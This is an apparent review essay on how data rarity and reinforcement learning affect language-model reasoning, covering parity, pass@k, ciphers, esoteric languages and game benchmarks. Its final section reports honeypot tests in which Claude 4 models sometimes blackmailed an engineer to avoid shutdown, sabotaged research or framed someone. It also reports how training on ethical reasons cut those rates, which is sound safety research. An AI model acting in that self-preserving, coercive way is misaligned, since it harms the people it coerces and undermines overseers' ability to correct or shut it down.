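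The table also assumes that the model has already learned the worked method well. The researchers proved, for a simplified model of linear predictors, that pretraining followed by STaR learns parity efficiently as long as the share of worked solutions does not shrink exponentially with the number of bits. But the amount of training in the proof grows as worked solutions become rarer. In the transformers, most versions of reinforcement learning succeeded when $p$ was 0.1. When $p$ was 0.05, they were unreliable after 20,000 steps of pretraining and succeeded more often after 50,000. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, answers could get longer without getting better. If the corpus contained no worked solutions, the filter would have nothing to select.

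### Multiplication and Llama models

Parity is an unusual task, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with long multiplication. They trained GPT-2 models on 808,000 products of four-, five- or seven-digit numbers, some with the steps of the schoolbook method and some with only the answer. When few examples included the steps, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero throughout pretraining. The threshold was close to a half, compared with a third for parity, probably because bare answers open with a marker that worked solutions lack, so the first token determines which kind of response follows.

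Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to as much as 100%. A blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in 10 billion times, so reinforcement learning almost never rewards an answer given without steps. But when the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples included steps, the models did not learn the schoolbook method in any of three pretraining runs, and reinforcement learning could not help.

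The researchers also tuned Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion weights, on school mathematics problems of which only 5% kept their worked solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model tuned with every worked solution. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap, then raised accuracy further with answers that no longer resembled the tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the early gains came from the few worked solutions and the later ones from Llama's original pretraining. This makes the experiment harder to interpret than the others, because Llama had probably seen far more worked mathematics than the 5% figure would imply. They raise a similar doubt about their tests on harder competition problems, because the models had probably already been tuned heavily on the same collection.

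### Does it add abilities or only bring them out?

In the parity study, reinforcement learning brought out a method that the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is all it currently does. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$,

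$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

With 256 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. A model with a high pass@256 can therefore find a solution, though it may do so rarely.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems that include images. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell.

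Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved, to check for lucky guesses, since a base model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two competition problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise the base model's results at every $k$.

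The pattern also appears in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence by itself, because a drop this size could be very few problems (one on a 30-problem test, for example).

#### How often the curves really cross

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. Across nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one crossover passed a statistical test. It passed narrowly and failed after correction for the number of tests. The tests often lacked the power to detect small losses, so these results do not rule out real crossovers.

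Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31% of its answers and the version trained by reinforcement learning in 12%. Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that had not appeared in one of the main training sets. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights started ahead of their base models but clearly fell behind when given many attempts. One of them was ProRL, whose developers had trained it for unusually long and presented it as evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. It was 11.4 points ahead of its base model on the first attempt but 2.1 points behind after 128 attempts. Two trained models with 7 billion weights did not clearly fall behind their base models.

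Yang traces the losses to 2 to 3% of the problems, on which the trained model, ProRL, kept repeating the same wrong answer. It failed on most of them even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. The usual explanation is that training makes easy problems easier and hard ones harder, but Yang found that hard problems also became easier on average. Problems that the base model solved equally often could change in opposite directions. The base model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, while ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. A problem could become harder when most of the base model's errors lead to the same wrong answer, because training that concentrates probability can strengthen that answer instead of a rare correct one.

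In controlled runs from one base model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version tuned on example solutions stayed ahead throughout. So reinforcement learning can recover a rare method on some problems and erase it on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a way to preserve a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only sometimes. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability. Solving new problems would require something else, such as distillation or search, according to the paper.

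#### Is the stage before it to blame?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to the tuning on example answers that often precedes reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed. Reinforcement learning improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model. If the model had first been tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, it improved first-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32.

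This cannot fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A test with 32 attempts might also miss a crossover that appears only after 100. A difference in what the base models already knew fits both results better.

### How much must pretraining supply?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models whose entire training they controlled. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

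On problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it could also improve pass@128 by up to 42%. The best training problems took 11 to 14 operations, and the base model could solve them occasionally. Training on these also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides had studied different cases. Benchmarks for mathematics and code mostly contain the kinds of problem that pretraining already covers well, so reinforcement learning has little to add.

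They also varied how often the pretraining problems used one setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These problems had up to 20 operations in a common setting, but only two in the rare one. Half of the later reinforcement learning problems used the rare setting. The model still failed on those problems when the rare setting had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

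The result is encouraging for learning deep structure, since the model needed only simple examples in the rare setting and could transfer the longer reasoning from the common one. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which is a lot of text for a rarely used proof technique. The 1% figure comes from one small model and one kind of problem, so it may not apply to larger models or other kinds of problems.

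Reinforcement learning also has difficulty with rare successes. GRPO compares the answers in a group, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer is wrong. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and writes eight answers at a time, this happens more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within many attempts. They also tried next-token training on harder problems before reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

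Other experiments also suggest that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the contents of the pretraining corpus. Bansal and colleagues found that direct reinforcement learning was less effective on competition mathematics than on school problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining made it much more effective. A model four times the size started from a higher level but gained no more from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies chess models with 5 million to 1 billion weights. Their pretraining loss predicts how well they play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improve more with each unit of it.

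### Building a procedure from its parts

A model can know the steps of a procedure without knowing the whole procedure. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this case using an artificial language of rewriting rules. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c" and another "bc" to become "a". A small transformer learned from chains of single rewrites, then had to reduce a long string to one symbol. On the harder problems, every solution made of single rewrites exceeded the 256-token limit.

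The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". For thousands of updates it mostly got better at single rewrites, before it came to rely mainly on combined ones. It also reused the same combinations on later problems.

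The pretrained model had already learned every rule, and with more room it could in principle have solved the same problems one rewrite at a time. Reinforcement learning added a compressed way to solve them rather than new facts about the language. This still goes further than the parity result, where the data already contained complete worked solutions.

Models whose pretraining data often included one reduction followed by another later learned to combine them. Models trained on about as many reductions in total, but fewer in succession, did much worse. A corpus can therefore contain plenty of examples of each step and still prepare a model badly for using the steps together.

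Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. They tested it on 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any of these even with 1,024. The trained model also correctly applied a new simplification on 7 of the 9 circuits where it came up, although no example had shown it and no training problem had required it.

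The choice of training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on mathematical skills separately gave strong results on each skill but did not reliably help with problems that combined them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes, from tasks with data structures, that a model must train on combined problems to learn how skills interact.

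Practice on short combinations can carry over to longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems improved on chains of three, from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, report that models trained on the arithmetic game Countdown could handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of operations. The models learned solutions that divide the work evenly before those that require a long chain, which remained difficult even with a reward for the right answer.

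### Rewards during pretraining

Most reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, and such problems are scarce compared with ordinary text. Several methods instead derive rewards from ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token and receives a reward if the prediction is right. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model predicts a whole segment of a document, and the reward depends on how the prediction compares with the original.

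*RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning according to how much it improves the prediction. If $c$ is the text so far, $x$ the true next token and $z$ the model's reasoning, the reward is

$$r = \log p(x\mid c,z)-\log p(x\mid c)$$

If reasoning raises the probability of the next step in a calculation from 1/64 to 1/2, the reward is 5 bits. For a comma that already has a probability of 95%, the reward can't exceed about 0.07 bits. The model therefore has a direct incentive to reason where reasoning helps, but none to reason about an obscure birthday.

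Applied in the last phase of pretraining, the method raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights by 19% on eight mathematics and science tests. But the reward comes from the text the developer supplies. If a proof technique appears in one document in a million, the model gets few chances to earn a reward for using it. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that rewarding next-token reasoning takes too much compute and requires a starting model that can already reason well.

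Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler combination. At each step, they calculated one update from reinforcement learning and another from worked solutions, then applied the average. Among the methods that used one worked solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every stage of pretraining they tested. The model produced a broader range of solutions, but its first-attempt accuracy was lower than with either method alone.

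### The reward is also a proxy

A reward for the final answer measures reasoning only indirectly. Even in the parity task, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a worked solution, and the method succeeds because guesses are right only half the time. The reward in the rewriting experiment was easier to exploit because it checked the format and the last symbol but not whether each rewrite was legal. A model could therefore earn the full reward with an invented rule.

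Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that, like STaR, trains on every successful answer in full. The STaR-like method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and most of its shortcuts were illegal because the model learned to copy any illegal rewrite that occurred in a successful answer. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed answers to the same problem, and it kept illegal rewrites rare.

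Another remedy is to score the steps as well. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their word problems, first-attempt accuracy on the longest ones rose by 4 to 5%. They could check every step because the program that generated each problem also recorded how to solve it. Such checking is seldom possible for problems taken from ordinary text.

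## Do today's strongest systems still do worse where training data is scarce?

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning used small models or artificial tasks, so they don't show how much rarity matters in a large commercial system. Rare tasks are also often harder than common ones for other reasons, so a fair test needs two equally difficult tasks that appear in training text at very different rates.

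### Ciphers with common and rare shifts

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed tests of this kind around 11 simple tasks and ran them on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Their clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Someone who knows the method can undo any shift, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, partly because members of puzzle forums use 13 to hide hints.

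GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with a shift of 1, 3 or 13, the three most common shifts in a large web corpus, but fewer than 3% with all other shifts. Difficulty is a poor explanation for this pattern. A shift of 13 is slightly easier because counting forwards or backwards gives the same letter, but there is no obvious reason why a shift of 2 should be harder than 3. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general method, but its accuracy also jumped at 13.

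The probability of the answer also mattered, even though a coded message has only one correct reading. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a coded message $c$ and a possible answer $a$,

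$$P(a\mid c)\propto P(c\mid a)\,P(a)$$

A perfect decoder sets $P(c\mid a)$ to zero for every wrong answer, so how common each answer is in ordinary text makes no difference. An imperfect decoder gives several answers a nonzero value, and the most common one then has an advantage. In one test, the correct answer contained the phrase "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. Suppose the model's $P(c\mid a)$ is 20 times higher for "chanted" than for "changed", but "changed" is 50 times more likely in that sentence before the code is considered. The model would then rate "changed" as 2.5 times more likely overall.

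Performance on most of the tasks depended little on how common the input was. The exception was a test on the birthdays of public figures, which a model can only recall.

The researchers used simple prompts to compare common and rare cases, and they do not claim that a model can't do the rare ones. They also expect any system that models the statistics of text to favour probable outputs. Their results are therefore good evidence that frequency affects performance, but not that next-token prediction makes a model more sensitive to frequency than another objective would if it were used on the same text.

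### A smaller effect in a reasoning model

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1 to see whether this training removed the effect.

The difference between common and rare tasks was much smaller for o1 than for earlier models. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second, while o1 was almost perfect at both. Such high scores could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers that shift letters by 12 and by 13 about equally well when the answer was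 a probable sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less probable.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also wrote longer reasoning for some rare tasks even when its accuracy barely dropped. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one.

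McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the bias if it could run code in addition to predicting text. Both their studies describe models released in 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely gave models a computer to work with.

### Small changes to a simple puzzle

A model can also fail when only the numbers in a question change. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

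The models did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls it has in total. So they could read the question, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps.

The results show that the models lacked a general rule, but they don't show that rarity was the reason, because the researchers did not measure how often each version of the puzzle appears in training text. The researchers have better evidence that exposure to a puzzle can hide the lack of a general rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the original puzzle became public, solved that puzzle almost perfectly but did badly on an unpublished version that featured both Alice and Bob. A small Llama model showed the same pattern after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of the original.

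Reasoning models did better on average, but many were still erratic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of difficult school mathematics problems, but only 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70% on three later versions, and their scores changed only slightly when the numbers in the puzzle changed, though similar puzzles may have been in their training data. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the study is better evidence about early reasoning models than about current ones.

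### The same 80 problems in rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models in March 2026 on 80 programming problems, from adding two whole numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. The models were asked for solutions in different programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript.

The other five were esoteric languages, which programmers create as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Befunge-98, the program is a grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. Any program that someone can write in Python can also be written in each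 of these five languages.

The models received documentation for each language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed six tests. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any esoteric language, and none solved a problem outside the easiest quarter. Three worked examples raised the average by less than one percentage point. The models improved more with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the software that runs the program, and GPT-5.4 achieved the highest score this way.

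*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six models as agents, using software that let them edit files and run commands. The agents could run programs any number of times, submit up to three answers to each problem and keep their files from one problem to the next. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

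| Language | GitHub repositories | Best score in March | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | – | – | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% | 6.3% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | – | – | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% | 2.5% |

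GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on the four languages and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. The two systems are almost equal on more common material. On SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test that uses real problems from Python projects, GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8%. The agents ran in different software, but when Sharma and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 to the software Kimi had used, it did about as well as before on the two languages they tried.

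### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the generator when something failed. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

A Brainfuck program has no named variables, so its writer must remember which memory cell holds which number and where the pointer is. Adding one step can shift the pointer and break everything after it. A Python program that generates the Brainfuck code can name each cell, work out the pointer movements and reuse the same routine for addition or for printing a number. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed the tests. It then wrote a generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed.

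To check that this method caused the high scores, the researchers told the agents to write the target language directly.

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6, problems solved of 80 | GPT-5.4, problems solved of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 27 | 29 |
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |

The results from March help separate the effect of the method from that of a workspace. GPT-5.4 had solved 2 Brainfuck problems with documentation alone and 5 with interpreter feedback. It solved 29 when it could keep files and test freely, even without generators. The workspace therefore made a large difference by itself, though generators made a larger one.

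The researchers also tried to teach the method to weaker agents. Written advice to build a generator made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Given a small library of working Python helper code that contained no solved problems, Sonnet solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. So most of these agents could apply the strategy but could not build the tools for it. Unlimited access to the interpreter did not help Haiku, although Opus improved each time it was allowed more test runs.

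### Are these languages rare or just difficult?

Even a programmer with years of experience in Brainfuck would find it slow and awkward, because its inventor designed it to be. Sharma and Chopra name the exotic syntax as the more important of two reasons why the benchmark is hard. The performance gap between Python and Brainfuck therefore can't measure only rarity, unlike the gap between two settings of the same cipher.

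They reply that difficulty alone does not push leading models down to single-digit scores. Models have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries, and they do well in Rust and other mainstream languages that are less common than Python. This shows that models can solve hard problems in a familiar form, but not how well they would do in Brainfuck if it were as common as Python.

The scores also don't rise consistently with the number of repositories. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five languages, yet in the agent tests it was the hardest or tied for hardest for every agent except Kimi. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, but scores on it were lower in March and higher in June. Repository counts are only a rough measure of what was in the training data, but they give little support to the idea that the rarest language is the hardest.

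The metaprogramming results support the same conclusion. An agent must know what Brainfuck's eight commands do to write a program that generates correct Brainfuck. Writing such generators let GPT-5.4 solve 50 more problems, so it already knew the commands or could learn them from the documentation, and its main difficulty was keeping track of a long program.

Some of the failures in March look like effects of rarity. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were not valid programs. In Whitespace, the models often began with a visible code marker or an English introduction, even when the prompt forbade visible characters, and a single visible character made the interpreter reject the program. The models produced a pattern common in ordinary text instead of the rare correct form, much as "changed" replaced "chanted" in the cipher test.

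Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could settle the cause. Researchers could invent a small language, keep its syntax the same and vary how much of it each model is trained on. Until then, the safest reading is that rarity accounts for many of the errors in syntax and the design of the languages for much of the rest.

### Complex new games

The argument over chess records included a forecast that language models would stall on complex games they had never seen. Lunt (2025) tested a version of this forecast with a small tournament, described in the LessWrong post *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*. Lunt uses "deep thinking" to mean searching a huge space of ideas and finding new insights along the way. In an earlier post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt argued that scaling had improved deep thinking much less than simpler kinds of reasoning.

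Lunt invented three games and paired each with a similar classic one. Four OpenAI models, a player that moved at random, and a group of five people counted as one player all played each other once at each game. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so the highest possible score in each game was five.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 |
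| Fantastical Chess (new) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Go on a small board | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Shove (new) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Four in a row | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Hugs and Kisses (new) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Novelty seems to have mattered less than complexity. GPT-5 scored 14 points on the new games and 13 on the classic ones, although Lunt had expected it to do better on the classic ones. People beat it at both kinds of chess, the most complex games. The people were mostly beginners, and with only one game between each pair of players, a lucky win could change the order. Even so, GPT-5 scored four points at Fantastical Chess, up from GPT-4.1's 2.5, which does not look like the plateau Lunt predicted models would reach unless developers changed the architecture.

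Earlier game-playing systems were often useless outside the one game they were built for, and NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* warns that a slight change to the rules or visuals can make them fail. A larger test, ARC-AGI-3, followed in 2026. It is a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unfamiliar. The player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games.

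According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard software and 99.9% with a version that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. This resembles noticing new patterns during a single game and building better strategies from them, which Lunt thought language models couldn't do.

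The two scores differ because the two setups let Astra remember different things. The standard software around the model, called a harness, let Astra carry only the notes it chose to write from one turn to the next. The other harness kept Astra's internal reasoning from turn to turn and condensed it when the conversation grew long. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to this second harness. That is a fair warning against comparing scores from different setups, but the harness preserved Astra's own reasoning and supplied no knowledge of the games.

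Progress continued after September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the same kind of support. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, the winning competition entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

The forecast was wrong if it meant that models would barely improve at new games, but a narrower version could still be right. ARC Prize chose games that ordinary people can solve, and a game with as many possibilities as chess may require much more searching. A review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, *hurtling through 2026*, found no proof yet that an AI agent could match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2, a complicated card game. Agents could play by themselves, but the strongest project the review mentions appeared to rely on software built specially for the game.

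### An uneven profile at the end of 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

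No training corpus contained these proofs, so the systems did not simply repeat something common. But djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. The most-discussed problems also have the largest literature of partial results and failed attempts, and a model can learn a great deal from that. The count is therefore weaker evidence of how well AI does in areas of mathematics that few people have written about.

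Results on routine research work are less impressive. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Outside OpenAI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

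### Frequency, checkable rewards or length?

For short tasks that a model completes without tools, data frequency is the explanation for weak performance with the best experimental support. In the cipher tests, accuracy fell sharply when the shift or the answer was less common, though little else changed. Models also have trouble recalling facts because those facts are rare in the training data.

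Rarity in the training data explains the successes of agents less well. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect programs in languages with very little public code, and Astra learned games that were new to it. Both systems turned an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces, such as Python functions or logical rules. Rarity may still matter a great deal for those pieces. An agent that knew no common programming language well would have had no language in which to write a generator for Brainfuck programs.

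Broadly, how well today's strongest systems do depends more closely on whether answers can be checked than on how much training data exists. When a program can score an answer, developers can use reinforcement learning to make a rare but successful method common. *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong forecast from before GPT-5, predicted that the gains from such training would not spread far beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. Those fields include formal proofs, programs with tests and games with a clear end, but much of an employee's work is harder to verify.

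But neither explanation easily accounts for OpenAI's two figures. Checkable rewards would favour serving code, because engineers can run it and measure its speed, whereas deciding whether a training run is healthy often takes judgement. Public data would also favour serving code, since plenty of software for serving models is open source and the records of large training runs mostly stay private. One possible reason for the low score is that serving code must fit a company's internal tools. Sharma and colleagues note that such tools and conventions are missing from public text, which would make this particular work rare there even though serving code in general is common.

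Task length could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose every step has the same chance of success and one failed step ruins the task. If an agent completes 79% of tasks of a certain length, it will complete only about 24% of tasks six times as long, because $0.79^6 \approx 0.24$. The best direct evidence that length matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, where the same model gained 37 points on the same games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But length can't explain the failures on ciphers or on the puzzle about Alice, which take only a few steps.

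These causes also affect one another. When a rare task required o1 to write far more tokens, it had more chances to make a mistake. Feedback can make length less of a problem, because an agent that notices an error can try again. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 12% of the time. If the agent can detect each failure and retry once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82%.

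The ability to check work along the way therefore seems to be the best single explanation for what agents do well in late 2026, while frequency in the training data explains more when a model must answer from memory or in one attempt. The evidence is mostly indirect, because frontier developers rarely publish what they trained on or which tasks they rewarded. Feedback also helps only systems that can act on it. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same unlimited interpreter access as GPT-5.4, but each solved only 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems.

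## Does the same bias affect what models learn about how to behave?

Developers can't list every situation in which a model should be honest or refuse to cause harm, so they train it on a sample of situations and rely on it to behave well in the rest. More than one rule usually fits the sample. Suppose that in every training example, an assistant finds embarrassing emails about a manager and doesn't use them to coerce the manager. The model could learn a narrow rule, to leave embarrassing emails alone, or a general one, not to coerce people.

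### When two rules fit the same examples

If the habit and the principle give the same probability to every token in the training examples $D$, then

$$L_D(\text{habit}) = L_D(\text{principle})$$

however differently the model would behave elsewhere. The outcome then depends on which rule gradient descent reaches more easily from the pretrained weights, and on training settings such as weight decay. Exact ties are rare in practice, but the small differences that break them may have more to do with wording than with conduct.

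A rare proof technique improves at least a few predictions, so learning it lowers the loss slightly. But when a principle and a habit predict the training text equally well, learning the principle lowers the loss no more than learning the habit. A developer can change this by adding situations in which the habit fails, or text that the principle helps to predict and the habit doesn't, such as the reasons for a decision.

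### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic tried both remedies after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, a model working as an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it can prevent this by blackmail. Such a test is called a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. The paper argues that in an unfamiliar setting the model acted as its pretraining text suggests an AI in a dramatic story would. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

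The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations and kept only those in which the assistant resisted. Training on these barely helped. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to act openly, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant still resisted, but it explained its ethical reasons more often, and training on them worked much better.

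In the best dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In each chat, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots, tests that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

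| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, resisted with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

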